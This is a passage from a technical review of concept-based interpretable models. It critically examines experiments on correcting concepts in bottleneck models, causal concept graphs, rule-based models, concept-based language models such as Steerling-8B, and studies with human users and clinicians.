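Dominici and colleagues tested this on CelebA with eleven concepts and one answer. They distorted the photos to make the models less accurate, then replaced concepts one at a time with their true values and measured accuracy on the labels they had not yet corrected. According to the paper's text, the Causal CGM gained about 15 percentage points after seven corrections, and up to 25 points on the concepts alone. The paper's plots contradict these figures, because both vertical axes are marked only up to 10 points. The gains were probably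 closer to 10. The gain on concepts still distinguishes the Causal CGM from a plain bottleneck, where it is always zero.

The first measure also makes plain bottlenecks look worse than they are. After seven corrections, five labels remain, and in a plain bottleneck only one of them, the answer, can change. If the answer improves by 10 points, the average over the five labels rises by only 2.

Accuracy on the answer alone is a fairer comparison, and the Causal CGM also does well by this measure. It needed three or four corrections to achieve an improvement that took ten in the concept embedding model and eleven in the plain bottleneck. The graph helps because it shows which concepts can affect the answer, so a user can skip the rest. The experimenters also corrected concepts in different orders, starting with those that had the most descendants in the Causal CGM and with the worst-predicted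 ones in the other two models. Results for the Causal CGM with a learned graph varied a lot between runs, because each run could produce a different graph.

De Felice and colleagues ran a similar test on C2BM. They corrected random concepts at the top of the causal graph, then went down level by level, measuring accuracy on everything further down. C2BM improved more than the other models with fewer corrections. Separate curves for the concepts and the answer show that C2BM differs from the other models mainly in how much the intermediate concepts improve. Correcting a single concept improved the answer about as much in C2BM as in models without a causal graph. The test also suits C2BM, because the order of corrections followed the true graph or, where no true graph was available, the graph that C2BM used.

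Counting only downstream variables hides a weakness of both graph models. A correction to one concept is evidence about its causes as well as its effects. If a doctor confirms bronchitis, the patient is more likely to be a smoker. But a graph model treats the correction as a do-intervention, which cuts the arrow from smoking to bronchitis and leaves the "smoker" score unchanged. The stochastic concept bottleneck, one of the competitors, learns how concepts vary together and can update them in any direction. De Felice and colleagues object that it also changes concepts because of spurious correlations. This objection is good if the user wants to know what an action would cause, but weaker if the user only wants better predictions for this patient.

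### What a successful correction leaves untested

When corrections improve the answer, the task predictor must be using the concepts in a sensible way. Corrections reveal little about the encoder, because they replace its scores. If a "curved beak" score really responds to the colour of the head, the test will look as successful after a user corrects the score as it would if the score responded to the beak.

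Developers can also train a model to respond to corrections. C2BM's training inserted corrections at random a quarter of the time, and the Causal CGM had an optional training term that rewarded large effects. A strong response from such a model is useful to someone who plans to correct it, but is weaker evidence of how the model reaches its predictions without corrections.

Correcting a model's concepts is most informative when it fails to fix the model's prediction. Debot and colleagues gave four models the true digits on MNIST-Addition, where the digits completely determine the sum.

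| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy with all digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck with a neural predictor | 97.41% | 100% |
| Concept embedding model | 92.44% | 94.68% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70% | 94.11% |
| CMR | 97.25% | 100% |

Even when every digit was correct, the concept embedding model still got about one sum in twenty wrong. Correcting a digit selects the right vector, but other information in that vector can still cause a wrong prediction. The Deep Concept Reasoner can also generate a wrong rule when the digits are right. CMR's perfect score is less surprising, because its rule selector took only the concepts as input in this experiment. The score does not show how CMR would respond when the selector uses the image.

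### Blocking a causal path

Dominici and colleagues also used do-interventions to measure a concept's effect, which they defined as the change in the predicted answer when they forced the concept from no to yes. They then blocked the path by fixing a child of that concept, measured the effect again, and divided the second effect by the first. They call the result the residual concept causal effect. These are the CelebA results:

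| Model | Effect before blocking (points) | Effect after blocking (points) | Residual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 5.58 | 5.46 | 98% |
| Concept embedding model | 1.00 | 1.06 | 106% |
| Causal CGM, graph from discovery algorithm | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Causal CGM, learned graph | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0% |

Both zeros follow from the architecture, because blocking leaves no path from the concept to the answer. The experiment therefore confirms that the program works as designed.

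A plain bottleneck could hardly have passed the test. Suppose its score for the surcharge is

a · smoker + b · bronchitis

Fixing bronchitis makes the second term constant. Changing "smoker" from 0 to 1 still raises the score by a, so the residual effect on the score is 100 percent. Small deviations, such as 98 or 106 percent, can arise when the model converts scores into probabilities or combines concepts non-linearly. The effect would disappear only if a were zero.

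Users of a plain bottleneck can still remove the direct influence of a concept such as "smoker" by fixing it at the same value for everyone or setting its weight to zero. The graph adds the ability to cut one route while leaving others open. For example, an insurer might want smoking to affect the surcharge through lung disease but not through yellow fingers.

For the learned graph, the drop from 0.04 to zero means little because the original effect was smaller than its margin of error. The same kind of model gave a better demonstration on dSprites, a dataset of images of coloured shapes, where the effect fell from 34 points to zero after blocking.

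### A hiring model with a biased manager

De Felice and colleagues applied blocking to a fairness problem. They invented a film role that requires a pointy nose and a hiring manager who favours attractive applicants. Using the CelebA labels, they defined two new attributes:

- Qualified: the person is attractive, or wears both heavy makeup and lipstick.
- Should be hired: the person is qualified and has a pointy nose.

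The experiment measured how much setting "attractive" to a new value changed the hiring prediction, before and after fixing "qualified". With "qualified" fixed, the effect in C2BM was 0.0 percent. The effect rose from 12.3 to 21.9 percent in a linear bottleneck, hardly changed in a bottleneck with a neural predictor (12.5 to 11.8), and fell from 30.9 to 14.8 in the stochastic bottleneck. It probably rose in the linear model because fixing "qualified" can move applicants closer to the threshold for being hired, where the same change in score makes a larger difference to the probability.

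C2BM's zero effect follows from its graph, in which the only path from "attractive" to "should be hired" passes through "qualified". With that path blocked, changing the "attractive" score no longer affects the hiring prediction, but attractive and unattractive applicants may still have different chances. As in the surcharge example, the weights that C2BM computes from the photo could still bias the prediction. A test for this would compare how often the blocked model hires attractive and unattractive people with the same kind of nose. De Felice and colleagues measured only the effect of changing the concept.

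### Digits in misleading colours

The same authors tested whether a causal graph protects a model from a misleading pattern in its training data. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. In training, all odd digits were green and all even digits were red or blue. The test data reversed the colours, so a model that had learned "green means odd" would be wrong every time.

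Every model failed this test, including C2BM. Its discovery algorithm found a link between colour and parity in the training data, and the language model correctly deleted the link using documents that the experimenters supplied. But the encoder was trained on the same coloured images, and deleting the link from the graph cannot stop the encoder from using colour to predict the digit.

The models differed once the experimenters corrected the digit. C2BM then reached about 90 percent accuracy, the largest improvement of any model. The other models still had a direct connection from colour to parity, so the misleading colour could outweigh the correct digit. Correcting the colour concept made no difference in any model, as one would expect if the encoders had already recognised the colours.

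Ninety percent is a good result for the graph, but a predictor that used only the digit would have scored 100% after the correction, because the digit determines whether the number is even. The remaining errors most likely come from the weights that C2BM computes from the image, where the digit still has the misleading colour. If so, deleting the false arrow helped, but colour still affected the prediction through those weights.

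### Adding rules during training

CMR lets people change its rules as well as its concepts. To test this, Debot and colleagues trained CMR on digit sums with a rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules, which forced it to learn compromises. One rule for the sum 3 excluded most digits but treated 1 and 3 as irrelevant for the first image and 0 and 2 as irrelevant for the second. It therefore held for four pairs:

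| First digit | Second digit | True sum | Does the rule for "3" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | yes |

For the last two pairs, the model can answer correctly only if the selector avoids this rule, so the model's accuracy depends on the selector more than a reader of the rulebook might think.

After 300 rounds of training, the experimenters added all but one of the missing correct rules and trained for another 100 rounds. Once the rulebook contained "3 if the digits are 1 and 2", the selector used it for that pair, and the old compromise rule narrowed to "3 if the digits are 3 and 0". CMR learned the correct rules this way in every run. A person can therefore improve the rules a model learns by adding related ones.

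The conditions were favourable because the experimenters knew every correct rule and supplied nearly all the missing ones. A second, more realistic test used the CEBaB restaurant reviews. The experimenters added rules from a decision tree and let CMR learn fifteen more. Accuracy was about the same as without the tree's rules.

Adding a rule also doesn't force the model to use it, because the selector can pick another. An expert who wants to forbid something would have to edit the existing rules, but Debot and colleagues tested only additions.

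### Correct values that make predictions worse

The proof by Verghese and colleagues that a correction can do unlimited harm uses a small example with a known concept C, a hidden factor U and the answer

Y = C + b · U

where C and U are each 0 or 1 and b is a number greater than 1. The encoder predicts C, with occasional errors, and an unnamed neuron Z records whether the predicted concept differs from U. The task predictor can recover U by comparing Z with the concept score. This works even when the concept score is wrong, because Z was computed from the same wrong score.

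Take b = 10 and a case where C is 1 and U is 0, so the right answer is 1.

| | Concept score | Z | Value of U that the predictor recovers | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After correction | 1 (right) | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Before the correction, the prediction is off by 1. The user then corrects the concept, but Z stays the same. The predictor compares the new score with the old Z and, because they differ, recovers the wrong U. The prediction is now off by 10, and a larger b would increase the error.

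Correcting only some of the concepts can make a prediction worse, even when the concepts contain everything the task needs. Suppose glare makes a crow look grey, and the encoder marks both its wings and its tail as grey. A predictor trained on such errors may still output "crow". If a user corrects only the wings, the predictor's input becomes black wings and a grey tail, which may fit another species better.

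To find out how common such harm is, Verghese and colleagues trained models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders of correction for each model. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss, the error measure used in training, rose above its starting value at any intermediate stage. In models trained with a term that rewards good answers when all concepts are correct, correcting every concept lowered the loss slightly, by 0.0019, but 91.2 percent of the orders were harmful.

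That percentage makes the problem sound worse than it is, because any rise in loss counts, however small, and each order has 49 intermediate stages at which one could occur. The largest rise averaged 0.0054. Loss can also rise without changing any answer, for instance when the model gives the correct species a lower probability but still ranks it first. The experiment shows that partial corrections often increase loss slightly, but it does not measure how many correct answers become wrong.

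The problem was worse when the concepts left out more of the information that identifies the species. This fits the explanation, because a model with fewer useful concepts has to rely more on its unnamed neurons, which a correction does not update.

The proposed remedy trains the model on partially corrected concepts. At each step it takes a random set of corrected concepts, corrects one more, and penalises the model if its loss rises. The penalty cannot alter the concept scores, so the model has to adapt its predictor and its unnamed neurons. With this penalty, the largest rise in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and the share of correction orders containing a harmful stage fell from 91.2 to 51.4 percent. Accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78 percent. Verghese and colleagues list as a limitation that training used random orders, whereas a user would choose which concepts to check.

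### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that correcting a model's predicted concepts works poorly on noisy inputs if the model lets information bypass the concepts. Corrections should be especially valuable for such inputs, because a radiologist may be able to read a noisy x-ray that confuses a neural network.

The experiments added random noise to the images and then corrected the concepts. With all concepts correct, a plain bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but a concept embedding model was significantly less accurate on the noisy images.

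The cause is the input that the predictor receives after a correction. In a plain bottleneck, correcting "bone spurs" replaces its score with 1, a value the predictor received many times in training. Each correction by the radiologist therefore makes the predictor's input more like its training data. In a concept embedding model, the correction selects the vector c⁺, which the network has computed from the noisy x-ray, and the predictor may never have received a vector like it. The authors call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that helps on ordinary images becomes harmful on unusual ones.

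Dominici and colleagues had found the same problem with the Causal CGM, which also uses such vectors. On CIFAR-10, distorting the images sometimes produced unfamiliar vectors, which made corrections less effective in embedding-based models but not in the plain bottleneck. They considered this partly a side effect of the test set-up, but a user with a faulty scanner would face the same problem.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrections. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only the values of those concepts. In the invented knee example with two concepts, that would be 80 percent, no matter how noisy the x-ray is. A plain bottleneck can come close to this standard but cannot exceed the ceiling on clean images. Adding a bypass removes that limit, but the model may then fall short of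 the standard on noisy images.

Their remedy, MixCEM, tries to combine the advantages of both. It splits each concept vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a residual computed from the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) · residual

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. If the predicted probability of bone spurs is 0.5, the uncertainty is 1 and the residual disappears, so a correction inserts a constant, as in a plain bottleneck. If the probability is 0.95, the uncertainty is 0.29 and the model keeps 71 percent of the residual. The method uses uncertainty this way because concept predictions in the experiments were much less certain on noisy images. After training, it also recalibrates the probabilities to better reflect the model's uncertainty.

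MixCEM significantly improved accuracy on both ordinary and unfamiliar images, with and without corrections, according to the paper. However, the protection depends on the uncertainty signal, so if the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar x-ray, it keeps most of a misleading residual. MixCEM makes corrections more reliable, but its answers still don't depend on the concepts alone, because the bypass stays open by design on ordinary images.

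### Experts who make mistakes

In all these experiments the corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the simulated expert was never wrong. Real experts make mistakes, and an expert who is less accurate than the encoder will make the concept predictions less accurate on average.

This could easily happen with the bird data. If the online workers who described the CUB photos replaced all of the scores from a model in the CUB audit with their own judgements, the share that disagreed with the species-level labels would rise from about 5 percent to about 18 percent.

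Many of those disagreements would not be mistakes. If a branch hides a bird's black legs, a careful observer marks "black legs" as absent. A predictor trained on species-level labels treats that absence as evidence against every black-legged species, including the right one. It is reasonable to label either what is visible in the image or what is typical of the species, but an expert's correction based on the first convention misleads a model trained on the second.

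One response is to consult the expert only when that is likely to improve on the model's prediction. If the expert is right 85 percent of the time, asking should help when the model's confidence in a concept is 60 percent, but not when it is 95 percent and that confidence is justified. Verghese and colleagues cite work by Pugnana and colleagues (2026) on concept bottlenecks that learn to defer concepts to inaccurate experts. Any such scheme needs a realistic estimate of how often the expert is wrong about each concept. An overall average is not enough, because the x-rays that are hard for the model may also be hard for the radiologist.

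## Trials on language models

Most of the models so far choose from a fixed list of answers, such as 200 bird species. A model that writes text chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and the right choice depends on grammar, spelling and names as well as the topic. No practical list of named concepts contains all that information. The largest concept-based language models therefore add unnamed components, and their accuracy means little unless we know how much those components contribute.

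### Classifying text with corrected labels

Text classification is an easier test, and a model can attempt it without unnamed components. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) inserted a concept layer between RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, and a linear layer that picks the class. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and got between 208 and 476 per dataset. A second model, which turns sentences into vectors, then scored how closely each concept matched each text. This takes much less computation than asking a large language model about every text-concept pair, so the method could handle datasets with 560,000 training texts.

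The black box in the table is RoBERTa-base fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Black box | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with corrected labels | Gap without correction | Gap with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.62 | 90.12 | 94.07 | −4.50 | −0.55 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.78 | 93.12 | 98.06 | −4.66 | +0.28 |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.08 | 90.09 | 94.53 | −4.99 | −0.55 |
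| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.17 | 98.31 | 99.28 | −0.86 | +0.11 |

The correction that closes the gap uses the training reviews' class labels. If ChatGPT proposed a concept for positive reviews and a training review is negative, the correction sets the concept's target score to zero, whatever the review contains. A negative review that praises the acting would therefore score zero for good acting. The concept layer learns to activate only the concepts of the class it predicts, so its scores reveal the class, much as species-level labels reveal the bird's species.

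Sun and colleagues say this step repairs poor automatic labels, and some of the improvement probably comes from removing errors. But the uncorrected gaps, close to five points on three datasets, are a better guide to the accuracy a model can reach using concepts judged from the text alone. They also built a text generator and a chatbot that detects toxic requests, and report that generation also matches that of ordinary models.

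### Protein models with an unnamed channel

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in masked amino acids much as a text model fills in missing words. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, trained such models with 718 named concepts. These include annotations from public databases, such as the protein's function or the organism it comes from, and physical properties that software calculates from the sequence.

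The network summarises the whole protein in one vector and predicts the concepts from it. A second component produces an unnamed vector for each masked position. A training penalty pushes this vector to differ from the named concepts, but Ismail and colleagues say it does not guarantee that. A linear layer then combines the concepts and the unnamed vector to predict the missing amino acid.

The named part is the same at every position in a protein, so on its own it would make the same prediction for every gap. All information about which amino acid belongs at each position therefore has to pass through the unnamed vector.

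The test measured perplexity on 10,000 antibodies. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every amino acid perfectly, while random guessing would give a perplexity of 33, the size of the vocabulary. LBSTER and ESM2 are ordinary protein models.

| Parameters | Concept model | LBSTER | ESM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 4.29 | 8.20 | – |
| 150 million | 3.20 | 2.97 | 4.84 |
| 650 million | 2.48 | – | 3.41 |
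| 3 billion | 2.50 | – | 3.01 |

The concept model beats an ordinary model of the same size in four of five comparisons and loses the fifth by 0.23. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in how they were built and trained. Ismail and colleagues also trained two other designs on the same data. At 150 million parameters, both reached lower perplexities (2.62 and 2.74) than the concept model, but they received as input some of the true concept values, which the concept model had to predict.

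To raise a property such as aromaticity, the method finds the amino acids that lower it most, masks them, sets the concept to a higher value and has the model fill in the masked positions. Ismail and colleagues report changes about three times as large as those from the two designs that take concept values as input. They calculated the properties from the new sequences, so this result does not depend on the model's concept scores.

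### How Steerling-8B divides up a prediction

Aya Ismail and Julius Adebayo, who co-wrote the protein paper, co-founded Guide Labs, a company that applies the idea to text. The company trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 1.35 trillion tokens and released it with *Steerling-8B* (2026). The model is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one at a time.

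An ordinary language model computes a vector h for each position, and a final linear layer turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B splits h into three parts just before that layer:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,700 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the residual. Because the final layer is linear, any token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions. For example, when a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to one passage of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

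This breakdown is exact only because the residual is defined as the remainder. The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless. The final layer of the finished model therefore receives the same vector h as it would without the split, so the concept module can change accuracy only by changing what the network learns. It does this in training by sometimes dropping the residual and sometimes replacing predicted concepts with labelled ones.

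Guide Labs' June 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the automated pipeline that produced the labels. A language model attached tags to 44 million short passages. Clustering and merging reduced 14 million distinct tags to the final list of concepts, and a smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training data. Another language model rated those labels on unseen passages and gave them an average score of 2.94, on a scale where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

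A label applies to a whole passage and does not identify the tokens that express the concept. Training therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π (1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is its predicted probability at token t. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

### Accuracy at matched and unmatched compute

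An earlier version of the design had no residual. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained ordinary and concept versions of the same networks on the same data. The two versions had nearly the same average accuracy on five standard tasks throughout training, and the researchers described interpretability as a "fixed tax" that does not grow with scale.

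The technical report tests this in more detail with the residual included. Guide Labs trained models of many sizes at several compute budgets and fitted the lowest loss (the error in predicting text) at each budget C to the formula

loss = a · C^α

Adding concepts changed the scaling exponent α from −0.060 to −0.070 in models that predict the next token, and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. A change in the exponent makes the difference in loss vary with compute, so it is not the "small, fixed offset" that Guide Labs describes. Taken literally, these exponents mean that each hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the concept model's loss by an extra 4.5 percent for next-token models, or 8.4 percent for diffusion models, compared with the ordinary model's. Guide Labs more plausibly attributes the steeper slope to the concept module holding back the smallest models. The module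 makes up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

The sweep is therefore evidence that the concept models' disadvantage does not grow over the range of compute tested, but that range is narrow. The report describes it as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets listed for the ordinary models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 17. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, 760 times the largest of those budgets, and has no ordinary counterpart of the same size. Its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 that Guide Labs had extrapolated from the smaller concept models.

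The table compares Steerling-8B with published open models of similar size. The averages cover seven benchmarks. The last column gives the average without GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Average score | Steerling-8B's gap | Gap without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | | |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | +2.3 | −1.7 |
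| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | −8.4 | −9.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | −8.8 | −9.9 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | −10.2 | −7.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | −15.7 | −14.4 |

Steerling-8B's lead over the first two models depends entirely on GSM8K. Its score on that benchmark rose from 14.0 to 44.4 percent during a late training phase that added mathematical text, so the lead probably reflects the choice of training data.

The deficits are hard to interpret too, because all six models used between 2 and 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B. Guide Labs also found that an overly aggressive masking schedule had damaged Steerling-8B's knowledge during training, a mistake unrelated to concepts. The table shows that a concept-based model can reach the level of some ordinary models from 2023, but it cannot show how much the concepts reduced accuracy.

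### What the named concepts contribute

Guide Labs measures reliance on the concepts by comparing the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score:

(|k part| + |u part|) / (|k part| + |u part| + |ε part|)

The final model averages 87.6 percent on this measure, up from 85.1 before the late training phase, so the residual accounts for about an eighth of the total. But the measure counts unnamed concepts along with named ones. If the named concepts (k) contribute 2, the unnamed concepts (u) 5 and the residual (ε) 1, the result is 87.5 percent, though the named concepts supply only a quarter of the total. For each token, the final model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones.

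Adding up absolute values can also hide cancellation. If k contributes +5, u contributes −5 and ε contributes +1, the measure is 91 percent, yet the token's final score is +1, the same as the residual's contribution. A more direct test, similar to Debot and Marra's independence score, would hold u and ε constant across inputs and count how many predicted tokens change.

People can name some of the unlabelled concepts afterwards, such as British spelling, broken characters and the word "you" in six languages (Guide Labs, *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). Concepts like these make individual predictions easier to follow, but a few good examples do not show that the other hundred thousand are understandable.

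At the February release, Guide Labs reported that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in the technical report, a smaller network trained from the start without a residual levelled off at about 31 percent accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending out of four, compared with 36 percent for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25 percent, so training without the residual cut the improvement over chance by almost half. Guide Labs kept the residual for this reason.

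Both findings can be true if the residual matters mainly while the network is learning. The second finding is harder to reconcile with the 2025 comparison, in which a design without a residual almost matched ordinary models. One possible explanation is that Guide Labs later compressed the vectors of the unnamed concepts to save memory, leaving those concepts less able to capture everything the named concepts miss.

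### Turning a concept up or down

A user can make Steerling-8B write more about a concept by adding that concept's vector to h, starting at a chosen layer. Suppression subtracts the vector and also lowers the scores of tokens associated with the concept. The second step is limited to those tokens because subtraction alone can affect unrelated ones. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" became more likely.

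A language model graded the results from 0 to 2, for how strongly the concept appeared and for the quality of the text.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the late training phase: no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before: concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before: steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After: steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

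At first, about a third of the less common concepts did not respond to steering at any strength, so having a vector for a concept inside the model does not by itself give reliable control over it. Both scores improved after the late training phase, which included practice at steering. Steering now produces the requested concept more strongly than the prompt did in the earlier model, but the text is worse and the combined score is about the same.

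### Traceable contributions without proofs

These designs let a user trace how much each concept added to a score, but none comes with formal verification or a causal graph. One could also prove simple statements about the text classifier, because its final weights are fixed. For instance, if a concept has a positive weight for "negative review", increasing its activation can never lower that class's score.

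Steerling-8B's named concepts alone cannot support any such statement about which token it will choose. Whatever their values, the unnamed concepts and the residual can make the model choose any token, much as CMR's rule selector can produce either answer when its rules disagree. The breakdown also doesn't explain how the 32 layers below it computed the concepts. Guide Labs acknowledges this and describes its notion of interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions about a prediction rather than a claim about every neuron.

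In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and people's understanding of how they do it may widen as models grow. Steerling-8B, the largest concept-based model tested here, is still far from the frontier. It answers 46.4 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and solves 8.5 percent of the short programming tasks in HumanEval, nearly all of which current frontier models solve. Guide Labs calculates that the concept module would take up less than 1 percent of the parameters in a frontier model, but the loss of accuracy could still be large on long reasoning or agentic work, which these experiments did not test.

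## Studies with users and in medical and field settings

Concept-based models are meant to help people decide when to accept or overrule a model's answer, but few researchers have tested this with people. In the existing studies, people usually make better decisions with a concept bottleneck than alone. Most of that benefit seems to come from the model's answer. The concepts add a small benefit that is hard to distinguish from chance.

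### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran the largest test, with 705 online participants. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a CUB photo showed. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The model was a plain bottleneck with six concepts and a linear task predictor. The experimenters picked the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten, and anyone who always copied it would score 80 percent.

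Participants had one of four levels of support, in most cases at random. The table shows how often they were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from each other. On sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support. Neither was significantly better than the model's answer alone, so the result does not show that adding concepts helped.

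The best evidence that showing people a model's concepts helps them comes from emails that the model misclassified. People who saw only the model's answer got 55 percent of these emails right, while people who also saw the concepts got 68 percent right. For sparrows that the model misclassified, seeing the concepts did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest mostly changed concepts that were wrong. On sparrows, users changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones. They were right more often on photos where they changed something (88 percent) than on other photos (79 percent). On emails, changing concepts made no significant difference.

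Excluding the people who never changed a concept raises accuracy on sparrows to 86 percent, significantly better than the 79 percent with the model's answer alone (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that interaction helps, but it is fragile because the exclusion removes the least active third of one group and nobody from the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, since the same exclusion did not produce a comparable gain on emails. This only partly resolves the problem, because motivation may matter more for unfamiliar birds than for familiar emails.

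Corrections may not have helped with emails because even perfect ones would have raised accuracy by less than a percentage point on average. The complete model was already 92.3 percent accurate on the test emails, and the task predictor was 93 percent accurate when it received the true concept labels. The email concepts were also harder to judge. When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they agreed on 90 percent of the bird concepts but only 74 percent of the email concepts.

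Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks can improve joint accuracy if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and users interact with the model. These conditions are plausible, but they come from comparing two tasks that differ in many ways. The set-up also favoured concepts, because the experimenters removed senders' addresses from the emails and chose bird photos in which every concept was visible.

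### Corrections by dermatologists and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors who had dermatology expertise. Each doctor diagnosed ten skin images with help from the model, which scored 22 concepts and was right on 70 percent of these images. The doctors could change each concept's score with a slider. The seven who did so were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the five who did not. Given the standard errors, the true effect could be roughly ten percentage points in either direction, so the results do not show whether corrections help doctors.

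In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. They chose better moves when they saw the concepts as well as the advice, but changing the concepts brought no significant further gain.

When people changed the concept values, they often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate. The answer improved mainly in a blackjack model that the experimenters had deliberately weakened. Furby and colleagues suspect this is because people and models give weight to different concepts. Another likely reason is that many changes were exploratory rather than corrective, such as moving a slider partway to see what would happen. The researchers classified nearly half of the doctors' changes and two thirds of the players' as exploratory, a behaviour that simulated experiments leave out.

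The doctors initially agreed with the model on 66 percent of the images where they changed a concept and on 82 percent of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction helps people calibrate their trust, since 66 percent is closer to the model's accuracy. But the doctors may have been more likely to try the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

The evidence is mixed on whether concepts help people predict a model's outputs, which is Barbiero and colleagues' criterion for interpretability. Bogani and colleagues cite studies in which concept explanations helped, while Furby and colleagues cite others in which the explanations did poorly. They also cite a finding that people prefer to see at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in most CUB models.

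### When people are unsure about a concept

People describing a bird are often unsure whether a concept is present, especially when part of the bird is hidden. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe two birds each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour, participants chose the plausible options and gave each a probability. The researchers used the resulting 4,984 feature descriptions as corrections to concept embedding models.

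Some of these corrections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and others did the reverse. Participants also tended to overestimate high probabilities and underestimate low ones. The test was harder than normal use because about half of the photos were ones that the models consistently got wrong.

The original CUB annotations record confidence only in words such as "probably". Collins and colleagues found that the benefit of a correction could depend heavily on the number they substituted for "probably". Training on uncertain labels made models more robust to uncertain corrections, although too much uncertainty in training was harmful. The participants never worked with a model, so the experiment shows how realistic human judgements affect a model's accuracy, but not whether people and models make good decisions together.

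### Clinical studies

In *Interpretable and Intervenable Ultrasonography-based Machine Learning Models for Pediatric Appendicitis*, Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2023) built concept bottleneck models that use ultrasound images to predict the diagnosis, severity and management of suspected appendicitis in children. Clinicians can inspect the concepts and interact with them. The study aimed to develop and validate the models, not to test whether doctors treat children better with them.

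Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, cite that work and examine corrections more closely on three sets of breast ultrasound images. The corrections came from labels by two experienced readers, with a senior reader to settle disagreements. For each correction, they recorded whether the model's loss (its prediction error) rose or fell. On average,

loss after correction = loss before + harm − useful gain

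where harm counts only the increases and useful gain only the decreases. Suppose the loss before correction is 0.60. With a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.20, it falls to 0.45. A model that responds more weakly might have a harm of only 0.02 but a gain of 0.10, which leaves the loss at 0.52. The second model looks safer but helps less.

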